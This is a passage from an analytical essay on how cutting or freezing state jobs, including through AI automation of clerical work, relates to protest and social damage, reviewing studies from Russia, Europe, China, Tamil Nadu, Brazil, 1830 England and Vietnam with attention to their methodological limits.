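Joining a demonstration is riskier than answering a questionnaire. *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (2017), also by Rosenfeld, examines who joined the Moscow protests that began in December 2011 over fraud in Russia's parliamentary election and continued into 2013.

An opinion poll is a poor way to study who protests, because a random sample contains few protesters. Epidemiologists have the same problem with rare diseases and solve it with case-control studies. They recruit patients (the cases), draw a separate sample of other people (the controls) and compare how common a suspected cause is in the two groups. If 40% of the patients smoke and 20% of the controls do, smokers are more likely to have the disease.

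The cases were protesters whom the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, interviewed at four Moscow demonstrations, choosing them at fixed intervals in the crowd. Only the last two surveys, in September 2012 and January 2013, asked about state employment, and they covered 1,130 protesters. The controls came from a national survey of 33,997 people that another pollster, the Foundation for Public Opinion, carried out in November 2009. Rosenfeld compared the protesters mainly with residents of Moscow and the surrounding region. Some of these residents probably joined the protests later, and the statistical model accounted for this.

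State employees were 0.62 times as likely to protest as people who did not work for the state, after adjusting for age, sex and political ideology. Among the middle class, the ratio was 0.74, with a margin of error from 0.56 to 0.98, so the gap in this group could be large or almost zero.

In the city of Moscow, state professionals made up a slightly larger share of the protesters than of the population (1.18 times), but private-sector professionals were much more overrepresented (2.13 times). State employees outside the middle class hardly took part. Their share of the protesters was only about a fifth of their share of the population. Clerks with little education probably belong to this group, and software could take over their work more easily than that of other officials.

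Rosenfeld then estimated how many more people would have protested if the state middle class had taken part at the same rate as the private middle class. According to the model, 13.4% of the state middle class in Moscow and its region took part, compared with 18.1% of the private middle class. The state middle class there numbered about 1.88 million, so equal participation would have added about 90,000 protesters.

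That figure is almost certainly too high, because the model overestimates turnout. It implies that nearly 1.9 million people protested, about a tenth of the area's 18.5 million. The opposition's highest attendance figures for 13 demonstrations add up to only about a million, even counting repeat protesters each time they went. Rosenfeld also ran the model with turnout fixed at lower levels, and multiplying the resulting gaps by 1.88 million gives the following.

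| Share of residents who protested | State middle class's likelihood of protesting, relative to the private middle class | Missing protesters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (based on police figures) | 0.68 | about 4,000 |
| 5.5% (based on opposition figures) | 0.73 | about 55,000 |
| about 10% (the model's own estimate) | 0.74 | about 90,000 |

The ratio hardly depends on turnout, which makes the main finding more credible, but the number of missing protesters is very uncertain. Under each of the three assumptions, the missing protesters would have made the protests about 5 to 7% larger. State employment probably made the protests somewhat smaller, but this does not show that it saved the government.

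### Do loyal people choose state jobs?

Cautious or loyal people may be more likely to choose state jobs, rather than becoming that way after they are hired. If so, dismissing officials would have less effect on their politics, because their loyalty would not depend on the job.

People who care about democracy might have been more willing to work for the state under President Yeltsin in the 1990s than under Putin. Rosenfeld therefore grouped state employees in the Moscow data by who was in power when they were about 25, assuming they had joined by then. The Yeltsin group's share of the protesters was 0.87 times its share of the population, compared with 0.79 for the Putin group and 0.44 for people who joined under communism. This fits self-selection to some extent, but even the Yeltsin group was underrepresented among the protesters.

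Protest rates by age suggest a different explanation. Middle-class state employees at or near retirement age protested much more than slightly younger ones, and the youngest protested least relative to their numbers. Rosenfeld argues that a pension makes it safer to protest, while young employees had the most to lose and the fewest alternatives. If that is right, state employees stay quiet because they might lose their jobs, and dismissing them removes that reason.

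Barnes describes two other checks that are more convincing. Rosenfeld surveyed Russian undergraduates and found that those who planned a state career supported democracy as much as those who planned a private one. Interviewers in Ukraine questioned the same people in 2003, 2004 and 2007, before and after the Orange Revolution, the mass protests of 2004–5. Middle-class respondents' support for democracy fell after they joined the state sector. This is better evidence than any comparison between different people at one moment, because it compares each person's views with their own earlier ones. But Ukrainian politics also changed a great deal in those years, and the survey doesn't show what would happen if the same people lost their state jobs.

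State-sector and private-sector workers may also differ little in their opinions, at least in Russia in later years. Survey figures in The Conversation (2019) show that 68% of state-sector workers and 69% of private-sector workers favoured more state power over the economy and politics. Trust in President Putin differed more, at 73% in the state sector and 64% in the private sector. By 2019, then, working in the private sector did little to make Russians more liberal.

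### State employees who lead protests

State employees also organise some of the largest protests against governments. In November 1995 the French prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented parliament with a plan to cut the budget deficit. Civil servants and public utility workers went on strike and demonstrated against the job cuts and other savings, mostly in the weeks after the announcement. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) uses this episode as a case study. In Tunisia, many public employees belong to the UGTT, the national trade union federation. Its branches called strikes in the days before President Ben Ali fled in January 2011.

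These cases contradict Rosenfeld's results less than they seem to. The Moscow demonstrators objected to a stolen election, and a state employee who joined them risked a job for a political principle. The French strikers were defending their jobs. Older Russians also protested in 2005, when the government replaced in-kind benefits with cash. People who don't protest over elections may well protest over their own pay or pensions, so their silence about elections is a poor guide to how they would react to dismissal.

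State employees are also well placed to protest, because they share employers, often belong to the same union, and can stop trains, schools or tax collection by striking. Judging whether protests like the French ones are typical requires data on cuts in general rather than the surveys, because people remember large strikes and forget the many cuts that met little resistance.

### How budget cuts go with unrest

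Ponticelli and Voth compared budget changes with unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported for each country and year. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when government spending rose, 2.7 when it was cut by more than 3% of national income, and about four when it was cut by 5% or more. Tax rises made little difference to the number of incidents.

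Ponticelli and Voth then allowed for economic growth, population and the type of regime. A spending cut of 2.5% of national income was associated with 0.16 more incidents a year per 10 million people, an increase of about a fifth on the average of 0.72. Most of the increase was in demonstrations, riots and general strikes. Cuts were also associated with more political assassinations and attempted revolutions, but the effect was smaller.

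A recession can cause both budget cuts and riots, so the link may not be causal. To address this, the researchers relied on politicians' tendency to copy neighbouring governments. When neighbouring countries cut spending by 1% of national income, a government cut its own by about 0.5% the following year. A neighbour's budget last year should not by itself start a riot at home, so cuts that follow a neighbour's example are a better test of cause. By this method, a cut of 2.5% was associated with 1.7 more incidents, over ten times the first estimate. The researchers' explanation is that governments avoid cuts when they expect riots, so the simple comparison understates the danger. That is plausible, but a tenfold gap is large, and the method assumes that neighbours' budgets affect unrest only through cuts at home. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

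Mozambique's public wage bill is 15% of national income. If a fifth of it went to core administration, removing a third of those posts would save about 1% of national income. The first estimate implies 0.07 more incidents per 10 million people in the year of the cut, or one for every 15 such cuts, and the second implies about 0.7. These predictions apply only if total spending falls. If the government spent the savings on nurses, there would be no budget cut, but the dismissed clerks might be just as angry.

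The European data are also least informative about less democratic states, which matter most here. Cuts were associated with more unrest in full democracies but had no detectable effect in less democratic states. Ponticelli and Voth suggest that such states may ban or violently suppress protests, or that newspapers may not report them. But they had only 267 annual observations for these states, compared with 904 for full democracies, and the margin of error is wide enough to include the full effect found in full democracies. Their 2011 working paper, also called *Austerity and Anarchy*, found that autocracies and democracies responded to cuts in broadly similar ways. Because the later estimate is imprecise and differs from the earlier finding, it does not show that autocrats can make cuts safely.

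### Poorer countries and public pay

Ponticelli and Voth repeated their test on non-European countries, using an automated count of protests reported in the world's news media between 1979 and 2014, and again found more protests when spending fell. They also cite a 1993 study of South America in the 1980s, which found that unrest rose before governments introduced austerity measures and fell once the measures took effect. The French strikes also came right after the announcement, and Italians protested in October and November 1994 against cuts planned for the following year. People seem to react to the prospect of a cut at least as much as to the cut itself, so a government that announced a large automation programme might face protests long before the software worked.

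Coface's *The Grapes of Wrath* (2025), a credit insurer's study of emerging economies, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the European research. It found that spending cuts tend to go with less unrest worldwide, while tax rises increase discontent in Latin America and in the most unequal countries. One possible reason for the difference is that governments in poorer countries often cut subsidies and investment rather than staff. Another is that they make cuts when they feel secure, so calm leads to cuts rather than the reverse.

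Public wages raise the same problem. Abdallah, Coady and Jirasavetakul (2023), in *Public-Private Wage Differentials and Interactions Across Countries and Time*, found that the public wage premium rises before elections and in economic downturns. Governments seem to treat state employees well when those governments most need support. Pay may therefore be highest when unrest is most likely, and a simple comparison could make generous pay look useless or even harmful for stability.

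Reports of recent protests rarely separate pay from other measures. Zawya, a business news site, describes a report to the United Nations General Assembly that attributes mass protests in Bangladesh, Kenya and Indonesia to austerity prescribed by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), including wage freezes, subsidy cuts and higher value-added tax. Food and fuel prices affect everyone, while a wage freeze directly affects only state employees and their families, so these protests are weak evidence of what a wage freeze or job cuts alone would do.

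### Whether private jobs replace public ones

Job cuts would do less harm if the private sector made up for them. A large public sector may crowd out private work, for example by raising taxes and wages or by encouraging graduates to wait for a state post. Behar and Mok (2013), in *Does Public-Sector Employment Fully Crowd Out Private-Sector Employment?*, measured this with data from up to 139 countries between 1988 and 2011. They averaged the data over four-year periods and compared each country with itself over time. Their equation, in simplified form, was

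private employment rate = b × public employment rate + controls

with both rates as percentages of the labour force. If b is 0, public jobs have no effect on private ones, and if it is −1, each public job displaces one private job. Their main estimate was −0.98, so 100 more public jobs went with 98 fewer private ones. Unemployment hardly changed.

Behar and Mok found the same pattern when public employment fell. By their estimates, a government that cut 1,000 posts would eventually see about 980 more private jobs. For cuts in public administration and defence alone, the estimated gain ranged from about 800 to 1,060 private jobs, depending on the method. In the 2019 journal version, they concluded that public jobs fully or almost fully crowd out private ones overall, though perhaps somewhat less in developing countries.

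These figures may be too optimistic. Many countries do not report private employment, so Behar and Mok calculated it by subtracting public employment from total employment. If a statistical office wrongly records an extra 2% of the labour force as state employees in one period, public employment appears to rise by two points and private employment to fall by two, while unemployment stays the same. This looks like full crowding-out, although nobody has changed jobs. Such errors are common in poor countries' statistics and push the estimate towards −1. One of Behar and Mok's methods, which uses past values of public employment, should reduce the problem. It gave the lower figure of 800 for public administration.

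Private employment calculated in this way also includes farm work, street trading and informal jobs, so if a records clerk loses a post with a pension and ends up selling phone credit, the lost job counts as fully replaced. The new jobs may also go to other people. A 50-year-old former official could stay unemployed while a firm that pays lower taxes hires two graduates. Total employment would rise, but the official would still have lost the safety net. The data end in 2011, long before private firms had AI that could do clerical work. If firms and ministries cut office jobs at the same time, private employers may hire fewer former officials than before.

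### The official who loses a post

None of these studies measures what happens to people's politics after a government takes away their state jobs. Rosenfeld compares people in state jobs with people in private ones, and dismissed officials may not resemble either group. If state jobs only hold people back from protesting, dismissed professionals would behave like those in private jobs. Under the Moscow model's high turnout figures, 10,000 dismissals would then produce about 480 more protesters. But most people in private jobs have not recently lost a secure one. Anger at the dismissal could make the increase much larger, while the need to find work or stay on good terms with officials could make it smaller. The state employees in Rosenfeld's samples might also find it hard to move to private jobs, since 90% of Russia's state employees in 2006 had only ever worked for the state.

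Dismissals also affect the officials who remain, who may become more obedient for fear of being next or may strike to protect themselves. Comparing state and private employees doesn't show which is more likely. People still waiting for a state job are even harder to identify in these data. University students made up twice as large a share of the Moscow protesters as of the city's population, but students everywhere protest for many reasons, and nobody asked these students whether they had hoped for a state job.

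Researchers would have to follow officials before and after dismissal, and compare them with similar officials who kept their jobs, to measure the effect of losing a state job. To measure the effect of losing the chance to get one, they would need a case in which a government changed its hiring for reasons unrelated to local politics.

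## Natural experiments: when the state hires more, or stops hiring

A natural experiment is an event that affects some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Researchers can then compare the two groups almost as if people had been assigned to them at random. Suppose one Indian state stops hiring clerks while the others continue. If the share of young graduates in work then falls by 10 percentage points in that state and by 1 point in the others, the freeze probably caused the 9-point difference, provided that employment would otherwise have changed by the same amount everywhere. Nobody can observe whether it would have, and many of the doubts about the studies below concern that assumption.

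### State firms in China and the threat of unrest

A province with many state jobs may be calm because of them, or the government may create jobs where it expects trouble. Wen (2022), in *State Employment as a Strategy of Autocratic Control in China*, got round this problem by looking at how state-owned firms in the rest of China reacted to conflict in Xinjiang, a region in the far west where a separatist movement among the Uyghur minority has long sought independence. Wen assumed that officials elsewhere worried more when there had been more incidents in Xinjiang and when more Uyghurs lived locally, and measured the threat as

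threat = incidents in Xinjiang in the previous year × Uyghur share of the county's population

A county with twice the Uyghur share therefore counts as twice as threatened. Wen then compared ethnic minority men, the group most likely to join such a conflict, with everyone else in the same places and years. This third comparison matters because China joined the World Trade Organization and reformed its state firms around that time, and those changes affected workers of every kind. The data came from a household survey that covered 17 provinces between 2002 and 2009 but not Xinjiang.

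When the threat rose, state firms employed more minority men, private firms employed fewer, and minority men's pay went up. Minority women's employment showed no clear change. Incidents had no detectable effect before they happened, which is reassuring because they couldn't have influenced earlier hiring.

The effect on state jobs was small. At the median level of conflict, raising a county's Uyghur share by one standard deviation (a measure of how much counties typically differ) raised minority men's chance of working for a state firm by 0.48 percentage points. Since 64% of the minority men in the sample worked for state firms, that is an increase of under 1%. Wen reports it as 22.6% of their state employment, a figure that comes from dividing 0.48 by 2.13. The result is also based on only about 4,100 observations of minority men. To test whether chance could explain the result, Wen shuffled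 minority status among the respondents 500 times and repeated the analysis. About 7% of the shuffled versions gave a larger effect than the real data.

Private firms' employment of minority men fell by 0.33 points, which would offset about two-thirds of the state hiring, though this result weakens in several checks. The men's total employment barely changed, so the policy seems to have moved men from private jobs to state ones more than it found work for men without jobs. If it kept them quiet, the more likely reason is that they now depended on the state, as did the Moscow professionals Rosenfeld studied.

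Wen also estimated how much the government in effect pays state firms to hire minority men. State firms had 45.95 other workers for each minority man and private firms had 62.17, so

implied subsidy = 1 − 45.95 / 62.17 ≈ 0.26

State firms behave as though the government covered 26% of a minority man's wage. The formula behind this figure assumes that state and private firms combine workers in the same way, and it counts anything else that raises the state's share of minority men as subsidy, including discrimination by private employers. Wen uses the figure only as a rough benchmark, but it is the closest thing to a measurement of p, the value of an official's political support in the earlier example. For a post that costs 100, it would put p at about 26, far below the 80 at which the hypothetical ruler kept the official despite the software. However, few of these workers were officials, and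 26% is an average over calm and tense years.

The study shows that state firms hired as if officials expected jobs to prevent unrest. It can't show that the jobs worked, because Wen deliberately chose places where the threat never turned into conflict. Wen adds some weaker evidence that state jobs do reduce unrest. In the 1990s, provinces where state firms employed a larger share of workers had fewer protests, and protests spread when those firms laid off millions at the end of the decade. State firms hired more after floods and when foreign demand for Chinese exports fell, while private firms cut staff, as Rodrik's insurance theory would predict. The government also gave minority men more cash relief as the threat rose, mainly those without work. Since 2018 it has relied much more on surveillance and imprisonment to control the Uyghurs, so it evidently did not think jobs were enough.

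Tibet explicitly guaranteed state jobs to graduates, but there is no comparison group for judging the effects. Fischer and Zenz (2017), in *The Limits to Buying Stability in Tibet*, reconstructed public hiring in Tibetan areas from online advertisements for almost 110,000 posts. Until 2006 the Tibet Autonomous Region assigned state jobs to its university and vocational graduates. When it stopped, hiring fell from about 6,000 a year to 2,338 in 2007, and large protests broke out across Tibetan areas in 2008. In 2011 a new Communist Party secretary promised full employment for graduates, and the region hired 13,050 people the next year. By 2017 the government had apparently dropped the promise without announcing it, and that year it advertised 5,844 posts for an estimated 10,757 new graduates.

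The timing suggests that officials saw unemployed graduates as a danger, but it doesn't show that jobs calmed them. Tibetans had other grievances in 2008, including over their language and culture, and the region expanded policing and hiring in the same years. A fifth of the posts it advertised between 2011 and 2015 were in the police, courts and prisons, so some of the new jobs were part of the new repression. Fischer and Zenz suspect that the guarantee became hard to sustain as the number of graduates grew, a problem Egypt's graduate guarantee had run into long before.

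### Tamil Nadu stops hiring clerks

Tamil Nadu, a state in southern India, provides the closest evidence on what would happen if a government used AI to shrink its offices by attrition. Pay rises for state employees in the late 1990s had caused a financial crisis, and from November 2001 to July 2006 the state government stopped most recruitment for posts it considered non-essential, exempting doctors, teachers and police. *The Long-Run Costs of Highly Competitive Exams for Government Jobs* (Mangal 2022) shows that the freeze fell almost entirely on general office posts such as junior assistant and section officer, which are among the jobs that software could most easily take over. Vacancies in the affected services dropped by 86%, from about 2,100 a year to about 300.

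Tamil Nadu fills these posts by competitive examination, a process Mangal (2023) describes in *The Indian Labour Market through the Lens of Public Sector Recruitment*. The state's Public Service Commission announces vacancies, gives people a month or two to register, and holds a written test. For the lowest-ranking posts, which include typists and village record-keepers, the highest scorers then choose from the vacancies in order of rank. Higher posts also require an essay examination, and some an interview too. Around 1.5 million people sat at least one of these examinations in a typical year between 2013 and 2019. Mangal estimates that the same number of vacancies on a popular online job platform would have attracted about 111,000 people. More than a quarter of the state's recent college graduates sat an examination in 2013, and over 100,000 people stay out of work to study full-time, according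 to a summary by Mangal quoted in the World Bank's *Weekly links June 9*.

Mangal (2024), in *How Much Are Government Jobs in Developing Countries Worth?*, inferred the value of a state job from how long candidates in Pune, India, were willing to keep searching for one. Benefits other than the wage made up at least two-thirds of that value, though the sample was only 147 people.

Candidates kept applying during the hiring freeze. The few recruitments that went ahead offered 75% fewer vacancies than before but received about as many applications. After adjusting for the number of vacancies, a recruitment drew nearly three times as many applications as before.

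To find out what the candidates were doing meanwhile, Mangal used national household surveys and a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (exposed men − older men in Tamil Nadu) − (exposed men − older men in other states)

The exposed men were college graduates aged 17 to 21 in 2001, who would normally have finished their degrees during the freeze. The older men were graduates surveyed before the freeze began. Subtracting the change in other states removes changes that affected young graduates across India.

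The freeze reduced the share of exposed men in work by 9.5 percentage points, from a base of 73%. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 2.4 to 17.7 points. Unemployment accounted for about half of the drop, and most of the rest came from men enrolling in further degrees, as applicants for government jobs often do. Employment showed no clear change among men who had graduated shortly before the freeze or men with too little schooling to sit the examinations. The result for the less-schooled men makes a general slump in Tamil Nadu an unlikely explanation. Wages in the state also rose by about 8%, which suggests that employment fell because fewer people were offering to work, not because employers wanted fewer workers.

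Employment fell by far more than the lost posts could explain. Mangal estimates that the freeze deprived at most 0.6% of each exposed year group of a state job, or roughly 550 people in a year group of about 97,000 male graduates. The 9.5-point fall in employment means that about 9,200 fewer of them were working, or 17 for every post lost. Even at the low end of the margin of error, four fewer were working for every post lost.

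Mangal suggests three reasons so many kept studying. The government never said how long the freeze would last, so anyone who stopped risked being out of practice when hiring resumed. Some candidates probably thought they were good enough to pass in a normal year and could wait for one. And with fewer examinations, overconfident candidates had fewer chances to find out they wouldn't pass.

### The same men a decade later

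Studying might have helped candidates later if it taught them skills that private employers value. Mangal checked this with a different household survey from 2014 to 2019, when the exposed men were in their thirties. The table gives the main results, again comparing the difference between exposed and older men in Tamil Nadu with the same difference elsewhere.

| Outcome | Average in the survey | Effect on exposed men | Margin of error |
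|---|---|---|---|
| Has a permanent government job | 11.9% | −5.2 points | −9.7 to −0.4 |
| Has no occupation | 1.4% | +2.2 points | 0.0 to +4.6 |
| Heads a household | 67.7% | −12.1 points | −18.5 to −5.4 |
| Is married | 94.4% | −9.8 points | −19.7 to −1.2 |
| Lives with parents or grandparents | 38.3% | +9.3 points | +1.8 to +16.7 |
| Has a working relative aged 55 or over at home | 5.9% | +7.8 points | +2.0 to +13.6 |
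| Household spending per earner | not applicable | about −11% | −21% to +3% |

The exposed men were slower to marry and set up their own homes, and older relatives put off retirement, apparently to help support them. Mangal also concludes that the men became less productive, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their own incomes showed no clear change, and the fall in spending per earner could be due to chance. In the journal version, *The long-run costs of highly competitive exams for government jobs* (2024), Mangal writes that these men "appear more likely to remain unemployed". The data don't support a much stronger claim, and a separate question in the same survey, on whether people were currently working, showed no effect.

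These later results are also less reliable than the early ones for other reasons. The survey has no data from before the freeze, so Mangal had to compare men of different ages at the same point in time. It also recorded ages so badly that a quarter of the men did not clearly belong to either age group until Mangal corrected the errors. The estimated fall in government jobs is about ten times what the lost vacancies could account for. Either the survey reached too many of the people whom the freeze hurt, or candidates' examination skills faded while they waited. If the first explanation is right, the estimates of the other long-run effects are probably too large as well.

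Mangal studied only men because few women graduates in India have paid work, which makes their employment a poor measure of the value of preparing for the examinations. The results therefore leave out women, who made up 55% of the candidates in 2019.

### How far the freeze resembles automation

Replacing departing staff with software would work much like Tamil Nadu's hiring freeze, except that the freeze was temporary and candidates expected it to end. If they had known that most of the posts were gone for good, many would presumably have looked for other work sooner, and fewer would have lost years to studying. But a government that automates gradually is unlikely to announce that the posts are gone for good. It might just advertise fewer each year and leave candidates to guess whether hiring will recover, which is roughly what kept them studying in Tamil Nadu.

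Candidates who gave up in the early 2000s could still look for clerical work in companies. That may be harder if companies automate clerical work at the same time as the state. Years of preparation could also count against applicants. A registered experiment, *Implications of Public Sector Hiring Structures on Private Sector Labor Markets*, is designed to measure this by having recruiters at a large Indian staffing firm evaluate résumés.

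The figure of 17 men out of work for each lost post should not be generalized, because the harm depends as much on how many people are waiting for posts as on how many posts are cut. A country that hires through connections instead of open examinations may have no comparable queue. But where many people take the examinations, a cut too small to show up in employment statistics could still delay the careers of a generation of graduates.

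Mangal did not measure protests. The party that imposed the freeze lost the 2006 state election, and its successor lifted the freeze within months. But the study does not connect the defeat to the freeze, and voters in Tamil Nadu turned out their government at most elections in that period. Of the three kinds of destabilisation, the freeze is evidence only for slower social damage.

Vacancies in Tamil Nadu have recently fallen again. The Chennai newspaper DT Next (2026) reports that the examination for middle-ranking office posts, such as revenue inspector and assistant, offered 6,500 vacancies in 2022, 2,540 in 2024, 640 in 2025 and 821 in 2026. The last two figures are the lowest since at least 2011, although several earlier years had only about 1,100. These figures cover only one group of state examinations, and DT Next gives no official reason for the fall. The head of a coaching centre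 told the newspaper that candidates were ready to protest unless the government added posts. *Why India's youth compete fiercely for government jobs* (Nigam, 2026) mentions recent demonstrations over a leaked examination paper and attributes the competition for state jobs to the shortage of other secure work.

### Close elections and municipal jobs in Brazil

Examinations leave politicians in Tamil Nadu little say over who gets a post, but mayors in Brazil have more. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) uses close elections to measure how they use it. A party that wins a town with 50.3% of the vote probably has similar supporters to one that loses with 49.7%. If the winner's supporters then get many more municipal jobs, the victory is almost certainly the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because the effect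 appears as a sudden jump at the point where a party goes from losing to winning.

Using records of every public employee in Brazil between 1997 and 2014, Colonnelli and colleagues found that political connections greatly increased a person's chance of getting a public job, both in offices and in frontline work such as teaching and health care. They attribute much of this effect to patronage, and found that political hiring brought in less competent people.

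This changes the earlier calculation, which assumed that the hypothetical official and the software did work of equal value. Suppose a party supporter does work worth only 40 while software does work worth 60. Keeping the supporter then nets p − 60 and automating nets 40, so the ruler keeps the supporter only if their political support, p, is worth more than 100 instead of 80. Poor staff therefore make automation more attractive, but the most loyal supporters may well bring in that much support. Close races also provide little evidence about towns where one party always wins. A mayor there may not need to reward anyone, or may have filled every office with supporters years ago.

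### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

In 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England set fire to barns and smashed threshing machines. Separating grain from the stalk by hand had been one of their main sources of winter work, and the machines replaced it. Many farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", an invented leader after whom historians named the riots.

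Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest. Using new data on where farmers had adopted them, they found more riots in parishes that had the machines. But farmers might have bought machines where labourers were already troublesome, so the researchers also compared parishes by soil. Heavy soil made farmers more likely to use the machines and had nothing to do with a parish's politics in 1830. This comparison also pointed to the machines as an important cause of the riots. It could still mislead if heavy soil made labourers poorer or angrier in some other way, for example by leaving a parish dependent on a single crop.

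The machines provoked less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made them poorer. By analogy, automating government offices should be most dangerous where private employers have few jobs for former clerks.

But clerks differ from farm labourers. Labourers made up much of the population in the rural parishes that rioted, whereas core administrators are a tiny minority in low-income countries. Many clerks have pensions and legal protection, while the labourers had little beyond parish poor relief. On the other hand, the labourers' quarrel was with private farmers, and dismissed clerks would blame the government. The riots are evidence only about mass protest. The Duke of Wellington's government fell during the riots, in November 1830, but this happened amid a dispute over electoral reform, and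 a comparison of parishes can't show whether the riots contributed.

The labourers also knew which machine had taken their work, so the riots are a better guide to how people react to dismissals than to attrition. A graduate who never gets a government job usually can't tell whether software is to blame. But published vacancy figures make the loss easier to see, and candidates in Tamil Nadu were ready to protest over the figure alone.

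## What happened when governments cut or withheld state jobs

Tamil Nadu's hiring freeze is unusual because a researcher could trace the people it hurt. Most governments that cut state jobs leave much poorer records, and nobody can say what would have happened without the cuts. But these records cover a much wider range of cases than the natural experiments do. The cuts, none of them caused by AI, run from small redundancy schemes to tens of millions of layoffs, and some were in countries where the government fell.

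### Forty-one programmes, and the staff who came back

Haltiwanger and Singh's *Cross-Country Evidence on Public Sector Retrenchment* (1999) is the widest record, comparing 41 retrenchment programmes in 37 developing and formerly communist countries. They worked mainly from internal World Bank documents and long interviews with Bank staff who knew the countries. They examined why each government cut jobs, how many it cut, whether people left voluntarily, what compensation they received and whether the programme targeted particular kinds of workers.

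Their most striking finding was that a significant fraction of the programmes later rehired people who had left, which defeated the purpose. Rehiring also changes the cost. A government pays once to remove an employee and then saves the wage every year, so

payback period in years = one-off cost / (yearly wage saving × share of posts that stay empty)

Suppose a government employs 1,000 clerks who each cost 100 a year, and it pays each of them 250 to leave. If it refills none of the posts, it spends 250,000 and saves 100,000 a year, recovering the money in two and a half years. If it refills 400 of them, it saves only 60,000 a year and needs more than four years. This calculation leaves out the work that no longer gets done and the political damage from strikes and lost votes.

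Rehiring seems likely for two reasons. Voluntary severance appeals most to people who can easily find other work, and they are often the accountants and engineers an office can least spare. A new minister may also want posts to give away, as the patronage theory implies. Software could reduce the need for rehiring if it did the leavers' work, but a government that paid staff to leave before the software worked might have to pay others to replace them.

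Haltiwanger and Singh had little quantitative information on outcomes, and they studied programmes that World Bank staff happened to know well. A ministry that simply stopped replacing its typists would not appear in such a survey.

The country histories below have a different bias. They were chosen because they are well known, and cuts mostly become well known when something dramatic follows. If five of 100 large cuts were soon followed by the fall of the government, and people remembered all five but only five of the other 95, half of the remembered cuts would have been followed by a government's fall, ten times the true rate. The histories are therefore evidence of how a cut might lead to unrest, but not of how often it does.

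### China lays off its state workers

In the late 1990s, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization, its leaders told loss-making state firms to lay off workers, merge, sell themselves or close. Estimates of the job losses differ because they count different groups. *Contentious Origins of Authoritarian Social Protection* (Zhu, 2024) gives 29.7 million laid-off workers between 1998 and 2003. *Short-Term Pain, Long-Term Stain* (Lan and Zhu, 2026) puts the number displaced by privatisation at over 40 million. *China's Old Working Class* (2022), an essay in the Asia-Pacific Journal, cites estimates of 50 million to over 70 million that include workers at "collective" firms, which were mostly under local government control. It also cites a World Bank count in which employment in state and urban collective firms halved, from 145 million in 1994 to 72 million in 2006.

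Six in ten workers in China's state firms lost their jobs between 1998 and 2004, according to China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights organisation in Hong Kong. Most were over 35 and had few qualifications. They lost much more than a wage, since state firms had provided housing, medical care, schools and pensions. In a survey by the official trade union federation, only 18% of those laid off had found new jobs. Relatives often worked for the same firm and lost their jobs together, so they could not support one another. Rodrik's insurance theory describes the same problem in countries that depend on one export.

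The Chinese government paid laid-off state workers compensation, but not much. At first many stayed formally attached to their old firms and drew a basic living allowance, which the state began to merge into ordinary unemployment insurance in 2005, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Subsistence living for millions of former state workers*. The new pension system counted years in a state firm as years of contributions, although nobody had paid in. A pension required 15 years, so a worker with 12 years' service had to pay for three more, which was hard without a steady job. The state later let workers who could afford it buy the missing years with a single payment. In 1999 it also set up a minimum income scheme, the *dibao*, which the essay argues was meant to pacify protesting workers. In a 2007 study of 1,209 people in six cities, only 3 to 7% thought the scheme covered their basic needs.

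Many workers protested, mostly about their own firms. Of 156 labour protests that researchers documented between 2004 and 2007, 58 involved state firms, and 39 demanded better compensation for restructuring. Some disputes lasted years or even decades, and China Labour Bulletin (2013) reports that the authorities persecuted, silenced or imprisoned workers' leaders. The protests never became a national movement, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

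Zhu offers evidence that protest also won concessions. Chinese counties collect their own social security contributions, so Zhu could compare their collection efforts. The number of laid-off state workers explained 46% of the variation in what counties collected from firms outside the state sector. Counties with many layoffs might have differed in other ways, so Zhu also estimated the effect of layoffs using where the state had set up firms decades earlier, for reasons unrelated to the 1990s, and got similar results. Layoffs led to more protests, and the protests led to more redistribution. Zhu Rongji, then premier, made a similar argument in a 2000 speech, saying social security was needed to prevent "shocks to social stability".

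The money came largely from private employers, whom local governments pressed to pay contributions they had often avoided. This was possible because China's private sector was growing quickly, from 440,000 enterprises in 1996 to 1.32 million in 2001. A poor country with few formal firms would have much less to collect.

According to Zhu, the state paid these workers in particular because they could organise. They had shared a factory, a neighbourhood and often their children's school, and they could say the state had broken its promise of lifetime care. Migrant workers had neither advantage and got much less. Clerks in one ministry would have similar advantages to the state workers, though there would be far fewer of them.

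The damage to public trust outlasted the protests. Lan and Zhu combined firm-level layoff data with national surveys and found that people in harder-hit counties trusted the government less and were more contentious more than a decade after privatisation peaked. Even laid-off workers whose living standards had risen a great deal remained distrustful. Lan and Zhu attribute this to well-connected insiders who grew rich from the sales, the broken promise of security, and people's worries about society at large. The study compares counties, and the harder-hit ones may have had other troubles. But if the finding is right, later prosperity doesn't restore trust. Automating an office doesn't involve selling factories, but a minister who dismissed clerks and gave the software contract to a friend could cause similar resentment.

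### Vietnam removes a layer of government

Vietnam is a closer parallel to administrative automation, because it is cutting government offices rather than factories. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that the country would cut one in five of its almost two million public jobs within five years. The government abolished or merged ministries, reduced 63 provinces and cities to 34, and closed all 696 district administrations in July 2025. It did this mainly to save money. Routine spending had long taken nearly 70% of the state budget, according to *Indicators of success in streamlining State apparatus* (Viet Nam News, 2026), an opinion piece in a state-run newspaper.

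In Vietnam, 209,598 officials and public employees left their posts in 2025, according to Viet Nam News' *Streamlining state apparatus*. That is about a tenth of the public workforce. Part-time workers in the communes, the lowest level of government, fell from more than 106,900 to just over 48,000, and the government plans to abolish those positions.

The net reduction is much less clear, because the departure figures leave out new hires. VietNamNet's *Vietnam proposes cutting nearly 75,000 public sector positions by 2031* (2026) gives about 2.07 million authorised positions for 2026, more than the government's count of employees in 2022, though the two figures may cover different organisations and some positions may be vacant. The latest proposal, which goes to the Communist Party's Politburo in December 2026, would remove 74,595 positions by 2031, or about 3.6%. This cut would come on top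 of the departures in 2025, but it is far below one in five. Three provinces have asked for more staff.

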